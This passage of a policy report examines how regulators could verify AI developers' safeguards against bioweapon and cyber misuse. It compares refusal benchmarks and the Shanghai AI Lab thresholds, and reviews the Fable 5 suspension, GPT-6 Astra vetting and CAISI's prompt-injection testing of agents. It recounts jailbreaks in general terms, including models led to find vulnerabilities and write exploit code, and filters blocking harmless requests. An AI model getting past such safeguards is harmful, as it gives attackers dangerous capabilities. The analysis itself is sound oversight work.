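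McCaslin and colleagues state that the standard concerns the quality of reporting, not of the tests, so a company could meet every item while describing a test that is far too easy. The standard is a process duty, and a useful one, since companies do not yet report consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and finds that each contains useful details missing from the others.

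When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent body, such as a government's AI safety institute, and printing a statement from that body in the report. An inspector from another country would then have to trust the statement, which is easier between allies than between the United States and China.

Secrecy causes a second difficulty. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that models quickly score so highly on the publicly described benchmarks that the results no longer tell them apart. Companies disclose too little about most of the other tests for outsiders to judge their quality. A regulator could choose a public test that any inspector can repeat, but it would need to replace the test often. A secret test lasts longer, but inspectors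 in other countries could use it only if countries shared it.

### The same model on two lists of questions

Refusal rates seem to avoid these problems because anyone can count refusals. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) cites Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98 per cent of bioweapons requests. A figure like that means little without knowing the requests. Shanghai AI Lab tested the same models on two sets of dangerous biology questions, with these results:

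| Model | Refusals, SciKnowEval questions | Refusals, SOSBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning switched on | 89.9% | 95.6% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.9% | 12.8% |

An inspector would rank GPT-4o slightly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet using the first set, but almost 40 points behind it using the second. If a rule required 90 per cent, GPT-4o would pass on the first set and fail on the second.

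Marshall and colleagues at SecureBio offer a shared list of 542 biology questions. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote them, keeping only those on which the reviewers agreed. Models should refuse 249 of the questions for everyone except specially vetted biosecurity staff. Another 149 concern legitimate research that someone could misuse, and models should answer them only for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are ordinary biology, or general questions about dangerous subjects, and models should always answer them. China's content standard also includes both questions that models should refuse and questions they should answer, but it does not require any on weapons.

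The middle group would complicate an inspection. A company that does not verify its users should refuse all 398 questions in the first two groups, while a company that vets researchers should answer 149 of them in its restricted service. An inspector would therefore have to test each service separately.

Two inspectors might also disagree about where a question belongs. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary of dangerous knowledge is gradual, but a fixed list at least settles where its own questions belong. Because the list consists of direct questions, a good score does not show how long the model would resist someone who kept rewording them.

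### The Shanghai thresholds

Shanghai AI Lab combines a model's refusals and knowledge in a single score and proposes a response based on that score. A model in the "green" zone can go into routine use. A model in the "yellow" zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the "red" zone, the developer should suspend work. This comes closer to the status "required under a stated condition" than anything in the American, EU or Chinese guidance on weapons, though it is only a research institute's proposal.

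The score for chemistry is the average of five numbers. Three are the shares of questions about chemical hazards that the model gets wrong, and the other two are its refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests. The threshold is the average that a model at the borderline would get. The lab assumes that such a model gets 56.7 per cent of the first knowledge test wrong, as human experts do, and 20 per cent of the other two. It also assumes refusal rates of 80 per cent, which gives

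(56.7 + 20 + 20 + 80 + 80) / 5 ≈ 51.3.

A lower score moves the model into the yellow zone. The lab calls 80 per cent a "minimum" refusal rate, but because it takes an average, a model can refuse less and make up for it by getting more knowledge questions wrong. A model that got 75 per cent of every knowledge test wrong would stay out of the yellow zone with an average refusal rate of 16 per cent. One that got only 20 per cent wrong would need a refusal rate of about 98 per cent.

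The biological threshold works the same way, with two knowledge tests instead of three. The lab's published results for two models show the effect:

| Part of the score | Borderline | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on hazardous biology | 39.5% | 28.4% | 12.9% |
| Wrong answers on toxic proteins | 20% | 52.0% | 13.3% |
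| Refusals, SciKnowEval questions | 80% | 100% | 89.9% |
| Refusals, SOSBench questions | 80% | 74.0% | 95.6% |
| Average | 54.9% | 63.6% | 52.9% |
| Zone | | Green | Yellow |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet refuses more than 80 per cent of both sets but is in the yellow zone. The smaller Llama model is in the green zone, although it refuses less than 80 per cent of one set. This is partly reasonable, because a knowledgeable model does more harm when its safeguards fail. But one inspector could treat 80 per cent as the minimum for each set and fail the Llama model, while another could look only at the average and pass it.

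Scores near the threshold are also unstable. On the chemical score, o4-mini gets 51.1 against a threshold of 51.3. The lab ran each test once, with a setting that makes a model's answers vary, so a second run could easily put o4-mini above the threshold. The 20 per cent figures are the lab's preliminary estimates of expert performance, and changing one to 25 would raise the chemical threshold by a point.

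Shanghai AI Lab calls the thresholds a preliminary reference that needs detailed study of the threats. Its later edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers five risks, including cyberattacks, but no longer covers biology or chemistry.

### Safeguard levels

GovAI's proposal of June 2026 is the most complete attempt at a common measure of safeguards. Companies would report refusals on shared benchmarks for each type of biological risk, how often their models refuse harmless requests, how easily people can get past the safeguards, and how the models perform when people succeed. They would report these results for each major deployment, because the same model can have strict filters on a company's own website and looser ones on a partner's platform. The requirements would become stricter as a model's uplift grew. GovAI also sketches how to combine the results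 into *safeguard levels*, which would show whether a deployment is protected well enough against a given kind of attacker.

This could combine the two ways of writing a duty. Suppose level 2 requires a model to refuse 95 per cent of a shared list, answer 98 per cent of the harmless questions on it, and resist testers of a stated skill for 40 hours. A law could then require level 2 for any model that gives novices significant help with laboratory work, without mentioning refusal training, data filters or output classifiers. A company could use any mixture of these, and an inspector would check the result instead of the method. Anthropic's newest filter, which was defeated by one attack after 30 hours, might not qualify, even if its design compared well with others.

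Inspectors could probably agree about most of this, provided they used the same list, the same definition of a skilled tester and the same count of hours. Two teams of testers would still differ in ability and luck, so a system that lasted 60 hours against one team might last 25 against another. Using several teams would give a more reliable result but cost more.

Combining the results is harder. An attacker can choose the weakest deployment and the most poorly protected subject, so a company's level should depend on the worst of these rather than the average. The same is true across companies, since an attacker can put each question to whichever model will answer it. Layers of protection within one deployment are different, because the attacker has to get past all of them. A low refusal rate behind a strong filter may be acceptable, and a combined score that penalised it would push companies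 to strengthen a layer that matters little. Testing the whole system at once avoids this, though inspectors would learn less about what happens if one layer fails.

Some safeguards are harder to score with a test. GovAI notes that current evaluations focus on the model and omit some of the protections around it, such as access controls and monitoring after release. There is also no shared test for whether a company vets biologists properly. Until there is, a level would have to include some named measures, such as verifying each researcher's institution, which the inspector would check from records.

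Defining levels would also leave open which models need them. A law that required level 2 above a certain uplift would need a way to measure that uplift, and the best laboratory trial so far gave an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A regulator could instead tie the levels to a benchmark score, which two inspectors can check, and accept that some models posing little danger would be required to have strong safeguards. It could also require level 2 for every model above a certain size unless the developer showed that the model gave little help, so the developer would have to meet level 2 when the evidence was unclear.

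## What releases, filings and inspections have shown

GovAI's safeguard levels are only a proposal, so the companies that built the strongest models of 2026 decided for themselves which safeguards to use and whether those were good enough. Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of three such decisions. In one case, the US government intervened three days after launch.

### Claude Mythos Preview

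In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), which describes its abilities and safety tests, it could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic offered the model to partners that maintain important software, under terms that restrict its use to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations.

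The release relied mainly on staged access, which resembles the head start for defenders that NIST describes. Anthropic also vetted the organisations to some extent by choosing them, though not necessarily the employees who use the model. Anthropic filtered the training data, but its description mentions only removing duplicates and classifying material, so an outsider cannot tell whether it also removed dangerous subjects.

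Other parts of the account are easier to confirm. Anyone can check that the model is not on general sale by trying to buy access, and the named partners can say whether they have it. Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, who examined it for risks of cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Every signatory to the EU Code has to analyse these four risks, so the same tests could be included in a European filing.

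Anthropic says its decision to restrict the model did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework it uses for severe risks. It also judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. An inspector who compared Anthropic's conduct with that policy would therefore have had no obvious objection to a general release. Similarly, laws that hold companies to their published frameworks, as California's does, can catch a company that breaks its commitments but would not have led to this restriction.

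### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners.

Fable 5 combined refusal training with classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and with later analysis of misuse patterns. Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that a trick that got slightly past the boundary would still not reach anything dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers from the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), private organisations and Anthropic itself attacked these safeguards for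 thousands of hours before launch. None found a *universal jailbreak*, which would unblock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June and access returned the next day, as *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also reported.

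If Anthropic had already recorded its users' nationality through a know-your-customer check, it might have been able to keep serving Americans. Few companies would have collected that information to keep out weapon makers, and none of the guidance on AI misuse recommends doing so. The order rested on export controls, which are binding, while the American guidance on misuse is voluntary. A company could have followed every recommendation in the NIST draft and still have had to withdraw its model within hours.

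Anthropic and the government reached different conclusions about the same bypass. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. It concluded that the bypass exposed none of the abilities that made the model dangerous. The NIST draft favours this kind of argument from marginal risk, while the EU's AI Office accepts it for releases only in exceptional circumstances. The government's reasoning is harder to assess because its letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence. The government may have rejected the comparison with other models, applied a stricter standard, or known something that it did not share.

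The episode also complicates any rule that would pass a model if skilled testers failed to find a universal jailbreak in a set number of hours. Fable 5 might well have passed such a test. The Amazon method was narrow, and the government acted anyway. A rule of this kind would have to state which bypasses count as failures, and whether a narrow one that yields routine security work is among them.

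Anthropic's remedy was much easier to check than the original dispute. It trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. An inspector with the Amazon report and an account could repeat the attempts and count how many were blocked. Anthropic also says that researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the suspension. But Anthropic had an interest in reporting a favourable opinion.

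Testers can also more easily tell a classifier's block from a trained refusal with Fable 5, because Anthropic said it would notify users when it blocked a request and send the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In borderline cases, the older model may be able to do what Fable 5 was blocked from doing, since Opus 4.8 was among the models that could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report.

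#### Scoring a jailbreak

Because nobody had an agreed way to decide how serious a bypass was, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack
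- how easily other people could find it

Two inspectors could probably agree on the second and third points if they used the same set of tasks. The first depends on which other tools they count, and much of the disagreement over Fable 5 was about this. The fourth changes over time, because a technique that needs specialist knowledge becomes easy to find once someone posts it, so the score would need a date. Anthropic's outline promises immediate action on the most severe class but does not include a score at which a company should withdraw a model.

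#### A moving target

Anthropic kept adjusting the safeguards after Fable 5 returned. The June classifier flagged more harmless coding work than its predecessor. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a change in August cut how often the system switched biology questions to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newest cybersecurity safeguards in the next version block 60 per cent fewer harmless requests. This is partly because users may now use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June.

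These changes may all be sensible, since strict filters also block ordinary questions from doctors and programmers. But an inspection of Fable 5 in June would have revealed little about the product on sale in September. The claims about the size of the biology change and its effect on misuse both come from the company, and a drop in blocked requests does not show whether the dangerous ones are still being blocked.

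Anthropic also changed its rules for keeping records that an inspector would need. At launch, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks. With Fable 5.1, it allowed eligible customers to use the model with no data retention until it could offer a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure under the customer's control. This protects customers' privacy, but an authority investigating suspected misuse might find no logs at Anthropic and have to ask the customer, who could be the suspect.

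### GPT-6 Astra and its vetted users

In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI rated its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models at that level. It said that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced functions at first, and released the model two days later with those functions restricted.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the model completes far more tasks under Daybreak Blue, a level of access for approved defenders, than under the standard safeguards. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92 per cent. For simulated attacks on a client's systems, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 per cent. Some limits remained under Daybreak Blue, as Astra fully completed only 3.5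 per cent of a separate set of advanced requests.

Much therefore depends on who passes the vetting. An inspector using a public account would find that the model almost never writes exploits, but someone who had obtained an approved defender's password could get it to write them nearly every time. OpenAI lists stolen identities of trusted users among the threats it considers. It verifies individual applicants' identities and requires them to turn on extra account security. Its terms also limit approved organisations to internal security work and forbid them to extend Daybreak to their own customers. Outsiders can read these terms but cannot easily learn how often OpenAI rejects applicants or how often approved users break the rules.

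Even less is publicly known about the first group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that it includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name them. Anthropic had named its main Glasswing partners, so a foreign authority could at least have asked them what access they had.

OpenAI treats Astra as "High" risk in biology and chemistry, one level below Critical, and uses a similar arrangement for those fields. A monitor blocks help such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. Life-science organisations can apply for a more permissive setting. OpenAI verifies the institution, reviews the intended use and keeps monitoring. NIST suggests a similar tier for high-impact laboratory help, but no US rule requires it. Anthropic has also set up a biology access programme for Fable 5.1. If two of the largest developers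 now vet users for biology, a signatory to the EU Code without such checks may have more trouble arguing that its safeguards match the state of the art.

#### What outside testers found

SecureBio tested Astra's safeguards with its BioTIER question list. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests with biology requests, Astra received safety scores of 0.998 for the most severe requests and 0.970 for those with both good and bad uses.

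Both sets of results can be right, because the tests used different questions and different definitions of a safe answer. But if a regulator applied the 95 per cent refusal mark from China's content standard, Astra would pass on OpenAI's questions and fail on SecureBio's. The stricter behaviour also blocked more harmless requests. SecureBio found that Astra allowed 95.3 per cent of them, compared with 99 per cent for its predecessor.

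Some of OpenAI's gains on other tests probably look larger than they are. On a fixed set of attacks concerning high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol only 5.8 per cent. OpenAI points out that other AI systems wrote those attacks specifically to defeat earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly. Half of the attacks came from a system that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which makes Astra's result more credible. OpenAI also measures whether the model withstands repeated attempts like those of a persistent attacker.

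OpenAI faced a similar choice when it assessed how dangerous the model is without safeguards. One test has 60 questions about practical knowledge whose absence might hold back someone making a biological weapon, with a threshold at 80 per cent, the level of expert consensus. Astra answered 63 per cent correctly but refused many questions. OpenAI chose to count the refusals as correct answers, to avoid underestimating the model, which raised the score to 90 per cent. Two inspectors with identical transcripts could therefore put Astra on opposite sides of the threshold, depending on how they counted refusals.

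OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra's cybersecurity capabilities rested partly on the company's own evidence. The security firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts reported that Astra broke into a widely used browser without their guidance. It first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some protections, and needed another 12 hours to defeat the official one. An inspector who had only Irregular's results might have hesitated to call the model Critical. To its credit, OpenAI acted on its more alarming evidence, but a less scrupulous company could have published only the external test.

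Four private red-teaming organisations also tried to break the safeguards. They could see which layer had blocked an attempt, which ordinary users cannot, but they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's internal searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it added protections against them. Its leaders approved the launch based on an internal Safeguards Report. Only a summary is public because the full version includes details that could help attackers.

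### The three releases compared

| Safeguard | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | General training in behaviour | Yes | Yes, with a stricter setting for risky accounts |
| Data filtering | Data cleaned; no weapons filter mentioned in that account | Not among the safeguards Anthropic cites | Data filtered; aim mentioned is reducing personal information |
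| Staged access | Yes, for the whole model | Yes, through Mythos 5 | Yes, for advanced cyber and biology functions |
| Know-your-customer check | Anthropic chose organisations | Not for general users | For users seeking advanced functions |
| Output control | Not the basis for the limited release | Yes | Yes |
| Who outside could confirm some of it | Partners; government and other testers | CAISI, UK AISI, Amazon, users | SecureBio, Irregular, four red teams, vetted users |

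These accounts contain the least evidence of data filtering, although it is the only safeguard that the American, EU and Chinese guidance all name for weapons. Either company may filter out hazardous material without mentioning it, and outsiders could hardly tell. The two companies put most of their effort into output control and restricted access, which they could adjust after launch and often did.

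### What is known of Chinese developers

Chinese companies' use of these safeguards is harder to establish. China requires public chatbots to register users and filter content, but these measures are not aimed at weapons misuse and do not affect people who download a model's weights.

Refusal training has sometimes been weak. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, DeepSeek-V3, now an older model, refused far less often than the American models on both sets of dangerous biology questions. The Chinese industry's voluntary promise to prevent frontier risks does not specify which safeguard an inspector should look for.

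### What supervisors could check

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview and Fable 5 and a month before OpenAI released Astra. Both companies have signed the EU Code, so the AI Office should receive their Model Reports almost in full. It could also demand documents such as OpenAI's Safeguards Report, or ask for access to a model with its filters off. Anthropic's provider in the European Economic Area is an Irish company, which gives the Commission a legal address in the EU.

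The Commission's first known questions covered safety incidents at both companies. This is a sensible place to start, because a company either reported an incident or did not. The answers will not settle whether a company's safeguards were "appropriate" under Measure 5.1, and the Commission does not appear to have published a decision on that for any company. Until it does, other providers can only guess how strictly it will interpret that word.

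China's supervisors have the most specific tests. Before publicly releasing a chatbot that could influence public opinion, a provider must complete a safety assessment and file the service with the internet regulator. The provider or a third party it hires runs the assessment, using the sample sizes and pass marks in the national standard, and officials then review the filing. The standard does not list weapons, so a filing gives little evidence about weapons misuse. None of the three releases has gone through this process, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models to the public in mainland China.

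California officials enforcing SB 53 could start by going through the commitments in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the Mythos Preview system card mentions alongside Anthropic's scaling policy. The state would have more difficulty with Fable 5, because Anthropic had warned at launch that jailbreaks would probably be found. The Amazon report therefore did not by itself show that the company had broken a promise.

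Illinois will require audits from 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could find out things the public documents leave out, such as how many applicants a company turned away from its vetted programme. The value of the audits will depend largely on whether auditors must judge the quality of the safeguards or only confirm that the company followed its own plan. Judging by the three releases, confirming the plan would probably be easier but would miss some of the most important decisions.

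In practice, the strongest American check of 2026 was the export order, which came from outside all these arrangements. It took effect within hours and applied worldwide, with no published test or stated threshold. Anthropic complied but objected that the government should block unsafe releases only through a transparent process based on technical facts. It has since promised designated agencies earlier access to its models and safeguards before release, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. These commitments are voluntary, and an agency that tests a model in advance may still face pressure to act if someone finds a bypass a few days later.

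### Evidence that crosses borders

An inspector can test a foreign model without the company's help if its weights are public. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and several American ones. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. CAISI also tested agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, by planting hostile instructions in the material they worked on. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models.

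The choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But the result applies to a model, and a service built on it may behave differently. DeepSeek's website could have filters that a downloaded copy lacks, and any American model that CAISI reached through its maker's servers may have benefited from filters there. The requests also covered malicious uses in general, so the 94 per cent is not a rate for weapons. CAISI was a government body testing a rival country's products, which gives Chinese officials a reason to dismiss its findings, however carefully it worked.

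Outside testers need a company's permission to test its closed models, and so far companies have given it mainly to governments that cooperate with each other. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with both CAISI and UK AISI, whose work with the company has included joint red-teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse. UK AISI also red-teamed Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the results had no visible effect on the US decision to suspend the model. CAISI's opinion, which Anthropic describes as favourable, also carried no formal weight.

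The June order shows how one country can prevent another from inspecting a model. It covered "any foreign national", and Anthropic mentions no exception for officials. Read literally, it would have barred staff of UK AISI or the EU's AI Office from using Fable 5 while it was in force. A European inspector investigating the same jailbreak would have had to rely on Anthropic's description or wait until the US government allowed access.

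No government appears to have agreed to accept another's verdict on safeguards against weapons misuse. Testers that work for both companies and regulators may provide the closest thing to shared evidence. SecureBio examined Astra for OpenAI and is due to develop biological evaluations for the AI Office. If it used the same questions for both, a European official could compare a company's published refusal rate with the Office's own result. A company could also include British or American test results in its Model Report to the Office, which would be free to disagree with them. China's filing process has no obvious place for such results.
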